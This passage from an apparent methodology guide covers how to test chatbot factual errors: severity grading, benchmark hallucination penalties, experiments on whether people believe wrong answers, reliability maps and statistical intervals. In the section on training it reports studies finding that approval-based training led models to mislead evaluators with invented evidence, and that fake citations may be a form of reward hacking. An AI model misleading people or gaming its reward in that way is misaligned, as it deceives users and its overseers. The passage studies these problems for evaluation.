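| Minor injury with a slow recovery | Significant | Considerable |
| Minor injury with a quick recovery, or inconvenience | Minor | Significant |

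The number of people matters for chatbots too, because a product can give the same wrong deadline to everyone who asks. (The words "major" and "minor" have a second meaning in this table, which is confusing, and testers who borrow the framework should rename one set.)

Finally, the framework combines the harm with the likelihood of the error, which it sorts into five bands from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%). These bands are too wide to track progress, since a developer could cut an error from 55% of notes to 12% and stay in the "medium" band. They also hide the effect of scale. An error in 0.5% of notes is rated "very low" but would affect 5,000 notes in a million. Publishing the rate itself avoids both problems.

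The rates are specific to an old model and to a task in which the transcript contains the right answer. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the tests started from the company's product prompts, and two of the researchers graded the harm. The rule for a major error is easy to reuse for factual questions, though. A wrong answer is a major error if it would change what the person does.

### When one error forfeits all credit

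Some tests go further and give no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, released a benchmark in which a model reads a set of documents and writes something a law firm might need, such as a report on the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task with 57 marking criteria, all of which a model must meet to get any credit.

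The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, adds a check for hallucinations in each of its 120 private tasks. A hallucination is "material" if it would mislead a reader on a point of substance, and "minor" if it is a real error but unlikely to affect the legal interpretation. One material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, while minor ones don't affect it. Harvey had found in studies with legal professionals that hallucinations were a main factor in which documents lawyers preferred.

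| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark met more of the criteria than any other model in the top 15 but came tenth. The new hallucination rule probably lowered its score a lot, because the model averaged well over one material hallucination per task. The rule barely affected Astra for Law, which averaged 0.03 per task, or about four hallucinations in 120 tasks. Those could lower its score by at most three percentage points, so its low score comes almost entirely from having to meet every criterion. Publishing the scores with and without the hallucination rule would show how much each requirement lowers them.

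The rule makes sense when a single invented claim makes the whole document unsafe to use, as with a contract report that a board will rely on. But it gives a document with one material hallucination the same score as a document with ten, and one false alarm from the judges can give a good document that score too. Because the score depends so heavily on whether an error is classed as material or minor, people should check a sample of both kinds of decision. For short factual questions, where each answer stands alone, counting the grave errors is simpler and more informative.

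### Major errors in system cards

Developers' reports don't always separate serious errors from minor ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a test built from conversations in which users had reported factual errors. The test measures whether the new answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. The first measure counts a wrong middle name the same as an invented court case. OpenAI notes that the conversations are unusually error-prone, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

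OpenAI has measured major errors separately before. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports both the share of individual claims that were incorrect and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
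| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The share of incorrect claims was 2.8 times as high for o3 as for gpt-5-thinking, but the share of responses with a major error was 4.6 times as high. Someone who looked only at the share of incorrect claims would underestimate the improvement.

A rate of major errors is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the test. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate in the launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items in OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark. On a test with 500 answers, those rates would mean 21 errors and 10. Major errors would be fewer still, so a few marking decisions could change their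 rate a great deal.

### A scale for niche facts

The scale below grades only the harm an error would cause if the person believed the answer and acted on it. Whether people would believe the answer is a separate measurement.

| Level | What would happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trivial | The person would do the same thing anyway | The answer misspells the county clerk's name |
| 2. Minor | The person loses a little time or picks up a false belief that does no damage | It gives the records office's closing time as 5 p.m. instead of 4 p.m. |
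| 3. Serious | The person makes a wrong decision that takes real effort or money to put right | It names the wrong office for a property-tax appeal, so the owner has to file again |
| 4. Grave | The person suffers a loss they can't undo, or a serious injury | It gives an Arizona voter the old deadline for fixing a ballot signature |

Before the test, the question writer should record who is asking and what they plan to do with the answer, because an error about the farm in Faulkner County matters more to someone tracing a land title than to someone writing a quiz. The writer should also list in advance which mistakes would be grave, so that the models' answers can't influence the list. Omissions are rated for seriousness by the same rule. Markers can separately note how much of the answer is invented and how far off any dates and figures are.

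Two specialists should then grade each wrong or incomplete answer independently, without knowing which model wrote it. Wang's results suggest that two people are enough for most purposes. If one rater's scores have a reliability of r, the reliability of the average of k raters is approximately

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single human rater in that study had a reliability of 0.66, so two would reach about 0.80. A single judge model had a reliability of 0.374, and about ten would be needed to match the 0.85 of three people. Even ten wouldn't correct a bias they all share. A judge model can still help by picking out answers that might contain serious errors, as long as people grade those answers and check a random sample of the rest.

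If the two specialists' ratings differ by more than one level, or if only one of them considers an error grave, a third specialist should decide. The report should include how often this happened.

The results should give the number of answers at each level beside the error rate. Here are two invented models with 300 questions each.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 240 | 240 |
| Abstained | 30 | 30 |
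| Trivial errors | 8 | 17 |
| Minor errors | 18 | 6 |
| Serious errors | 4 | 1 |
| Grave errors | 0 | 6 |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |

Model D is the riskier choice, with a grave error in 2% of its answers. Model C made none in the test, but it might still make some in use. When a test finds no cases in n answers, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, which is 1% here. Testers who need a tighter limit can add questions on which a wrong answer would be grave, such as those about deadlines and doses. They should report those results separately, because a set made up mostly of such questions will exaggerate how often grave errors occur in ordinary use.

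## Measuring whether wrong answers convince people

A wrong answer misleads only the people who believe it. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 voters that this November's election is in December, and one of them believes it and misses the vote. It also tells 100 homeowners to file their property-tax appeals with the wrong office, and 90 believe it. The second error is less severe for each person misled, but it probably does more damage overall.

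The severity levels assume that the person believes the answer, so they can't show this difference. Specialists can grade severity because they know the right answer. But to measure persuasiveness, meaning how far an answer moves people towards believing it, testers need people who don't know the right answer, like most of those who would ask the question.

### Before-and-after experiments

The basic experiment has four steps:

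1. Ask people the question, and have them give an answer and their confidence in it from 0 to 100%.
2. Assign them at random to see the model's wrong answer, a correct answer or no answer.
3. Ask for their answer and confidence again.
4. Tell everyone the right answer.

The adoption rate is the share of people shown the wrong answer who switch to it. Confidence change also captures smaller shifts. Count confidence in the wrong answer as positive and confidence in any other answer as negative, so that the scale runs from −100 to 100. Then

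confidence change = (confidence after − confidence before) / 2

Suppose someone is 90% sure that the farm in *Loveless v. Diehl* was in Faulkner County, reads that it was in Polk County, and is then only 10% sure it was in Faulkner. They have moved 40 points towards the wrong answer without adopting it: (−10 − (−90)) / 2 = 40.

The comparison groups matter because some people change their answer when asked a second time. Suppose 62 of 100 people shown the wrong answer, "Polk County", adopt it, and 3 of 100 people shown no answer also switch to it. The wrong answer's net effect is then 59 percentage points. If 66 of 100 people shown the right answer, "Faulkner County", adopt it, the right answer is only slightly more convincing than the wrong one.

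### Advisers that argue for wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and in the first two experiments got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser. The AI adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. It was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to invent facts.

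In the first four conversations, the AI adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows the share of participants who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Initial confidence | Expected by chance | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
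|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 40% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 39% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 3% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 3% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 5% | 90% | 55% | – |

After exclusions, the experiments had 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants. About half the participants in the third saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, and some in the fourth played the adviser, so each of these percentages comes from a small group of about 35 to 80 people.

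None of the experiments had a group that saw no answer. Jones and colleagues instead estimated how many people would switch by chance as (1 − c)/2, where c is initial confidence. Someone who is completely unsure would switch half the time, and someone who is certain would never switch. (The chance figures for the second and fourth experiments apply this formula to the average confidence.)

In the first experiment, 61% of people switched to the answer given by an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row, but about 40% would have switched by chance. The third experiment's result is more worrying, because 48% of people who were almost certain of a correct answer gave it up for a false one.

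Only the third experiment's figures cover false answers alone. In the other experiments, the adviser's final answer was false about half the time. In the first experiment, people adopted 82% of the false answers and 76% of the true ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the adviser had been right in all four earlier conversations, people adopted 96% of the false answers, but that group had only 24 people.

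### The effect of an adviser's record

When people got feedback, they relied more on an adviser that had been right before. The adviser's record made no significant difference when they got none, and the gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could easily be chance. Someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure court case rarely finds out later whether the answer was right, so the results without feedback are closer to everyday use.

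Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in an assistant mostly started high and fell when feedback revealed errors, rather than starting low and growing as the assistant proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After four correct answers, the rate was 90%, which was not a significant increase.

That comparison understates the effect of a good record, because the adviser was usually right in the first conversations but only half the time in the last. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations with the same mix of true and false answers, the rate rose from 74% to 90%. This increase was significant, but only marginally so in an analysis that used more of the data. Earlier correct answers probably make a later wrong answer more convincing, but they can add little when trust is already high.

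A good record barely helped human advisers, who went from 50% to 51% in the same comparison. Overall, participants ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. These two figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the participant's original answer, so they aren't adoption rates.

AI advisers were more persuasive when arguing for a true answer than for a false one, but mostly with people who were already confident. Across all four experiments, the advantage was about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% sure of their own answer and about one point with people who were 50% sure. People usually ask about niche facts because they don't know the answer, so they are likely to be in the less confident group.

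### Facts, accuracy and political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations moved people by an average of 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed.

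Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But only 62% of GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information and found no significant gain in persuasion. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The full set of conditions gives better evidence. Across them, inaccurate claims had no link with persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims, so false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones.

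Reading a single 200-word message from GPT-4o also moved people by roughly 7 points, compared with 10 for a conversation (both calculated from the published difference). A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. An experiment that measures belief only immediately after the answer will therefore overstate the lasting effect.

### Errors without a persuasive purpose

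Most wrong answers come from models meant to be helpful. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, came closer to this situation by offering people an AI assistant for reasoning puzzles. Hidden instructions determined whether its answers were right or wrong, and a comparison group had no assistant. The three experiments had 1,372 participants. In the first, people solved 71% of the puzzles with an accurate assistant, 46% with none and 31% with a faulty one, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

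The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. That figure comes from the first experiment and applies only after a participant had chosen to open the chat. It is also much larger than the 15-point fall in accuracy, because some people never opened the chat and more than half of the answers would have been wrong without it. The faulty assistant cost people about a third of the right answers they would otherwise have given:

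(46 − 31) / 46 ≈ 33%

The 80% figure measures how people treat a wrong answer once they have asked for it, and the 33% figure measures the harm compared with having no assistant. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when its answer was wrong.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation how reliable its answer is. In the first part of the study, 122 of the 301 participants read ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with each model's confidence, calculated from its internal probabilities.

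When a right answer and a wrong answer were paired at random, people gave the right one the higher estimate about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. Their confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it. The models are old. Participants also didn't give their own answer first, so the study measures whether people accepted an answer, not whether it changed their beliefs.

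*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which a total of 300 lay people rated answers to medical questions. The table shows the experiment in which 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answers from | Judged valid | Trustworthy (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
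| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and the differences in willingness to follow the advice were not significant. But the low-accuracy answers were not necessarily wrong. Four physicians had marked each answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and three "maybe" marks were enough to put an answer in the low group, so the group may include answers that no physician marked inaccurate. Participants also only imagined being the patient, so their ratings may not match what they would do when ill.

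### Training that made errors harder to spot

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval. People rate responses, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this training can make wrong answers more convincing without making right answers more common.

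Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. They accepted 41% of wrong answers about the passages before the training and 65% afterwards. With a more general reward, based on users' votes in a public chatbot comparison, the rate rose from 47% to 70%. For faulty programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Models that were instead rewarded for being correct misled people far less often.

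After the training, these models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, even though nobody had told them to mislead anyone. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs did no better than chance on these models. Results on deliberate deception therefore may not apply to errors that training accidentally makes more convincing.

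Later work found similar patterns in larger models but didn't establish the cause. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. They couldn't see how OpenAI had changed the training.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examines citations produced by models released at several stages of training. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in the models that had been through later training. An automatic scorer that saw only surface features of the citations preferred these models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Naboulsi concludes that training may have rewarded fake citations, but that models following the user's instruction to cite could also explain the results. Distinguishing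 between these explanations would require changing the reward during training and measuring fabrication again.

### Cheaper proxies for belief

Running an experiment on every wrong answer is expensive, so testers may instead want a feature they can count or a judgement they can collect quickly. They could also use language models to simulate readers. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated readers with 391 people who read Reddit messages on three topics, and the simulations were poor. The table shows how testers have checked this and other proxies.

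| Proxy | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | People's estimates that the answer is right | "I am not sure" clearly lowered them |
| Length | The same estimates | Longer explanations raised them |
| Number of checkable claims | Changes in political opinion | More claims went with larger changes |
| Number of citations | An automatic scorer | The scorer preferred more, but no people took part |
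| Ratings of the adviser | Adoption of its answers | People followed advisers they rated as unreliable |
| Simulated readers | Real changes of opinion | Models struggled to reproduce them |
| An expert's guess | Nothing in these studies | Unknown |

Stated certainty is the best-supported cause of belief, because Steyvers and colleagues varied it while keeping the question the same. When they selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's own confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Long explanations made people more confident but no better at this.

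The estimated correlation between checkable claims and persuasion was strong but imprecise, at 0.76 with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99. It comes from comparing whole strategies on political topics, so counting the dates and names in one answer about a county office may not predict whether people believe that answer.

There is less evidence on citations, and it comes from single cases. Wen and colleagues describe an evaluator who was convinced by invented statistics, and a neuroscientist in Peskoff and Stewart's study gave full marks to an answer citing an article nobody could find. A direct test would show people the same wrong answer with and without a fabricated reference. Peskoff and Stewart's coherence ratings need a similar check, since an answer can read well without convincing anyone.

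Researchers need to observe whether people adopt an assistant's answers, because people may do so even when they say they don't trust it. In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% adopted its final answer.

An expert who is already marking the answers can also guess who would be fooled, but a mistake that looks obvious to a specialist may be invisible to everyone else. The physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study had doubts about answers that most lay people judged valid. Testers could check these guesses by having specialists predict the adoption rate for 20 wrong answers, then showing those answers to lay people. If the predicted and actual rankings are close, testers could use the specialists' predictions to sort the remaining errors.

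### From persuasion experiments to ordinary errors

The high adoption rates in Jones's experiments don't show how often people believe ordinary chatbot errors. The advisers had instructions to argue, always opposed the participant's final answer and could reply to objections. Participants earned nothing extra for being right and weren't allowed to look anything up. A chatbot user whose money or vote depends on the answer might check it.

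For short factual answers, a closer comparison is the group in the third experiment that saw only a line such as "The correct answer is: A". Of these people, 17% adopted the answer they were shown, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. But the participants were 95% sure of a correct answer beforehand. People asking about a niche fact are usually unsure and could adopt the answer much more often, but none of the experiments gave bare hints to unsure people.

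The effect of feedback is more likely to carry over, because it appeared even when the adviser gave no arguments. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from an adviser that had always been right, and 6% followed a hint from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

The truth may give confident people less protection against ordinary errors. In the experiments, a model arguing for a false answer was usually arguing against the answer it would have given if asked normally. It conceded in 8% of those conversations, and few people adopted the false answer when it did. A model that places the farm in Polk County by mistake isn't arguing against its own answer, so its explanation may contain fewer signs that something is wrong.

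### Testing belief in niche answers

Testers can run the basic experiment on errors they have already found. Suppose they choose 24 questions that a chatbot got wrong and recruit 150 people who don't work in the field. Each person answers 12 of the questions, then sees the wrong answer for four, a correct answer for four and nothing for the other four. Rotating the questions gives 25 people per question in each condition. That is enough to estimate the overall adoption rate, but the rate for any one question would have a margin of error of up to about 20 points.

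The correct answers should match the wrong ones in length and tone, because otherwise participants could believe one more than the other because of how it is written. The simplest way to match them is to edit the chatbot's own response, for example by changing only "Polk" to "Faulkner". If the chatbot normally shows citations or a warning to check its answers, participants should see those too.

Open questions work better than two-option ones here. Few people would name Polk County without prompting, so nearly everyone who gives that answer after seeing it has taken it from the chatbot. Paying a small bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to think. Letting half of the participants search the web would show how many wrong answers people still believe after an ordinary attempt to check them.

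Participants shouldn't leave believing the errors. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a model argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. If the model had deceived a participant, the researchers said so afterwards and had it correct its false claims in a second conversation. For niche facts, a list of the right answers with links to the sources would usually be enough. Testers who want to measure how long a false belief lasts can ask participants again a few weeks later, but they should use harmless errors, because they can't correct them until then.

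## Reporting results as a map of where a model fails

A chatbot's overall error rate can hide large differences between subjects and places. A reliability map gives a separate result for each cell, which is one combination of conditions, such as one subject in one state. States United's early-2026 tests of ChatGPT and Google AI found no factual errors, but many candidate lists left people out. The table shows the share of written answers with an incomplete list.

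| Office | Arizona | Michigan | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 100% | 78% | 44% |
| Attorney general | 78% | 11% | no race |
| Secretary of state | 67% | 11% | no race |

The seven results average 56%, and none is within ten points of that average. Lists for Michigan's secretary of state were usually complete, while those for Arizona's governor never were. Arizona's field of candidates was large and still changing during the test.

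All seven percentages match counts out of nine, so each cell appears to contain only nine answers, mostly to the same question. Michigan and Pennsylvania differ by three answers in the race for governor.

### Choosing cells before testing

Testers should fix the cells before they see any results. Anyone who groups the questions afterwards can draw a boundary around a few chance failures and call it a weak spot. Four features are enough to define most cells:

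- subject, such as property tax or local history
- place, such as a county or region
- rarity, using a measure such as page views or citations, with the cut-offs set in advance
- question type, such as names, figures or deadlines

The number of cells grows quickly. Five subjects, four places, three levels of rarity and three question types make 180 cells, and filling each with 40 questions would take 7,200. Even CARTE, the French set by Almeida Carneiro and colleagues, has only about 19 questions for each combination of region and theme, and about nine for Corsica. A small team will learn more from four to six cells, chosen because people often ask about those subjects or because a wrong answer would do serious harm.

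Within each cell, testers should draw questions at random from a list of everything the cell covers, such as all the county offices in a region or all the papers in a field with fewer than 50 citations, because questions that come to mind easily tend to be about better-known facts. Every place should also get the same mix of subjects and question types, unlike the regions in CARTE.

Any cell with fewer questions than a minimum set in advance, such as 20, should appear on the map as "unknown", with its number of questions. Leaving it blank or filling it with the average of its neighbours could lead readers to assume that the model does about as well there as elsewhere.

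### What 20 or 40 questions can show

A cell with no errors in 20 questions may look safe. But if the true error rate were 14%, a model would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the result rules out only error rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 questions answered without an error.

For cells with some errors, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate:

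(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Six errors in 40 questions is an error rate of 15%, with an interval of roughly 7% to 29%. A reader who sees only "15%" can't tell that the true rate could be half or nearly double that.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small tests. If a model makes no errors on 20 questions, the formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, simulated thousands of tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that intervals from this formula contained the true rate much less often than they should. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which includes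 nearly every cell in a map.

A map also has many cells, so some will look unusually good or bad by chance. Suppose a model's true error rate is 15% in all 50 cells of a map, and each cell has 20 questions. On average, about two cells would show no errors and about three would show error rates of 30% or more. Testers should retest the worst cells with new questions before reporting a weak spot. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can also adjust comparisons for the number of cells.

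### Repeated answers and shared sources

Asking each question several times doesn't increase the number of questions tested. Suppose a tester asks 20 questions ten times each, and the chatbot gets three of them wrong every time and the other 17 right every time. That makes 30 wrong answers out of 200, or 15%. The interval for the error rate should be based on 3 wrong out of 20 questions, which gives 5% to 36%. Treating the answers as 200 separate results gives 11% to 21%, which is too narrow because the tester has seen how the chatbot does on only 20 questions.

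Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the answers to each question first and then calculating the uncertainty from those averages. Resampling whole questions is another way to respect the same rule:

1. Draw 20 questions at random from the 20, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all ten answers to each question drawn.
3. Calculate the error rate.
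4. Do this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Topaz and colleagues resampled their 69 biomedical passages this way to get the interval of 50.2% to 60.5% for their overall fabrication rate. Treating all 24,518 responses as independent would have given an interval of about 54.8% to 56.0%, which is far too narrow.

Resampling is unreliable in a single small cell. In the example with 20 questions, it gives a range of 0% to 30%, while the Wilson interval is 5% to 36%. If the chatbot had made no errors, every resample would also have none. The Wilson interval, with n set to the number of questions, is safer for a single cell. Resampling suits totals across the whole map.

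Questions can also depend on each other because they come from the same source. Miller's remedy is a larger standard error (the usual measure of how far a score might be off by chance), which adds a term for how similar the results within each group are:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s is the score on a question, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

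Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly with school maths problems. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. With ten variants of each of ten templates, also 100 problems, they varied by 9.2 points. A rough formula from survey research shows what a set is worth:

equivalent number of independent questions = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

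Here m is the number of questions per source, and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar results from the same source are. With ρ at 0.3, a cell of 40 questions, five from each of eight council websites, provides about as much information as 18 independent questions. Qiu also found that resampling whole sources fails when there are few of them. Intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates, and 53% of the time with two sources in a test of programming tasks.

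These limits matter most when a map compares two models. Using Miller's formula and example values, the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time is:

- about 30 points with 40 questions asked once
- about 17 points with 40 questions asked ten times
- about 15 points with 160 questions asked once

So 160 answers to different questions do slightly better than 400 answers to the same 40 questions. Repeating a sample of the questions is still useful because it shows whether the answers are stable, as Full Fact's daily tests did.

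### The record for each answer

Everything on the map should come from a table with one row per answer. The example below is invented, apart from the court case.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Cell | Law, Arkansas, rare, place names |
| Exact question | In which county was the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl* (1963)? |
| Right answer and source of truth | Faulkner County; the court's opinion, checked on 1 December 2026 |
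| Date and time | 3 December 2026, 10:40 |
| Product, model version and interface | The chatbot's website, with the version name it displayed |
| Search setting and other settings | Search off, new conversation, defaults otherwise |
| Full response | Saved text, with any citations |
| Outcome | Wrong |
| Severity | Level 3, for someone tracing a land title |
| Stated certainty | High; no hedging |
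| Persuasiveness | Measured: 15 of 25 readers adopted the answer |
| Raters | Two, with each person's original grades |

Evaluators should always label the persuasiveness entry as a measurement or an estimate. Most wrong answers will have only an estimate, and readers should be able to tell a specialist's guess from an experiment with 25 people.

Recording the model version can be difficult because developers often offer a general name, or alias, that points to whichever version they currently recommend. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer models through developer interfaces. All nine provided dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each alias pointed to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the companies gave outsiders a way to confirm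 that the model answering their questions was the one described in its published safety tests. Testers should use a dated version where they can, and record the date and time of each test either way.

The interface needs its own entry because the same model version can behave differently across interfaces. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes repeated tests in which Grok 4 scored a piece of pseudo-science. In October 2025, the web version's scores ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, although the company had documented no version change. The average through the developer interface stayed at about 25.

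Testers should save the question word for word. *The Wording Effect* (2026) found that when problems were reworded without changing their meaning, models lost 18.5% of the correct answers they had been most confident in.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) suggests using settings such as temperature to reduce random variation, and keeping them the same across runs. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose, because it can change the average score as well as the variation. Miller's advice is better for mapping how a public chatbot behaves, because users get the default settings.

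Publishing the rows, or at least the counts in each cell, lets readers draw different boundaries or use another denominator. In the 26-model reference test, changing the denominator more than doubled one model's fabrication rate.

### Two cells with different risks

The next example is illustrative, and all of its numbers are invented. A chatbot gets 20% of questions about voting deadlines wrong, but only 30% of readers believe those answers, perhaps because they have seen the date on a leaflet. It gets 8% of local history questions wrong, and 90% of readers believe those answers because they have no reason to doubt them. The share of answers that mislead someone is the error rate multiplied by the share of readers who believe the error:

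- voting deadlines: 20% × 30% = 6%
- local history: 8% × 90% = 7.2%

Answers in the cell with the lower error rate mislead slightly more people, although a real test with 40 questions per cell would be too small to distinguish 6% from 7.2%. Accounting for the severity of errors changes the comparison again. The table assumes that each answer goes to one reader and that people are equally likely to believe minor and severe errors.

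| Per 1,000 answers | Voting deadlines | Local history |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 80 |
| Readers misled | 60 | 72 |
| – by a trivial error | 12 | 0 |
| – by a minor error | 24 | 72 |
| – by a serious error | 12 | 0 |
| – by a grave error | 12 | 0 |

Twelve people in the first cell lose their vote, and nobody in the second suffers more than a harmless false belief. Now suppose the tester wants one number per cell and gives each misled reader 1 point for a trivial error, 2 for a minor one, 3 for a serious one and 4 for a grave one. Both cells score 144:

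12 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 12 × 3 + 12 × 4 = 144

72 × 2 = 144

The two cells would look identical on a map of combined scores. If a grave error counted for 10 points, the first cell would score 216, so the ranking depends on weights that most readers would never see. The separate figures also point to different remedies. The developer needs to make wrong answers about voting deadlines rarer, for instance by having the chatbot check the official page. Errors about local history are fairly rare, but nearly everyone believes them, so clearer signs of doubt would help more there.

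### Response drift and retesting

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean how far an answer deviates from a reference answer written by experts, rather than how answers change over time. Each of the 47 participants put 62 questions to ten chatbots and rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched the reference. A 5 counts as 0% deviation and a 1 as 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 47.0% deviation and Gemini 3 Flash 49.4%, while the other eight averaged between 77% and 81%.

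A correct answer with a different emphasis from the reference could get a low rating, so these percentages are not error rates. The pattern across subjects is more useful. Gemini's deviation was 26.3% on reasoning but 82.7% on specialist professional knowledge, where it did no better than chatbots with much worse overall scores. Someone choosing a chatbot for professional questions would need the second figure, although it comes from only 12 questions.

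Aledhari and colleagues call their results a temporal snapshot and leave tracking over time to later work. Their main evaluation ended in February 2026. By September, Vasilyev (2026) was testing Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash 3.6 in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. The earlier results don't cover these two models.

Vasilyev measured change over time by asking five chatbot set-ups to score the same government actions and proposed reforms twice in a row each day for 30 days. The scores are judgments, so they have no answer key, but the design separates random variation from change. The two runs on the same day showed how much a chatbot varied when given an identical prompt. Differences between days were larger, probably in part because the order of the items changed daily, and they grew slowly over the month.

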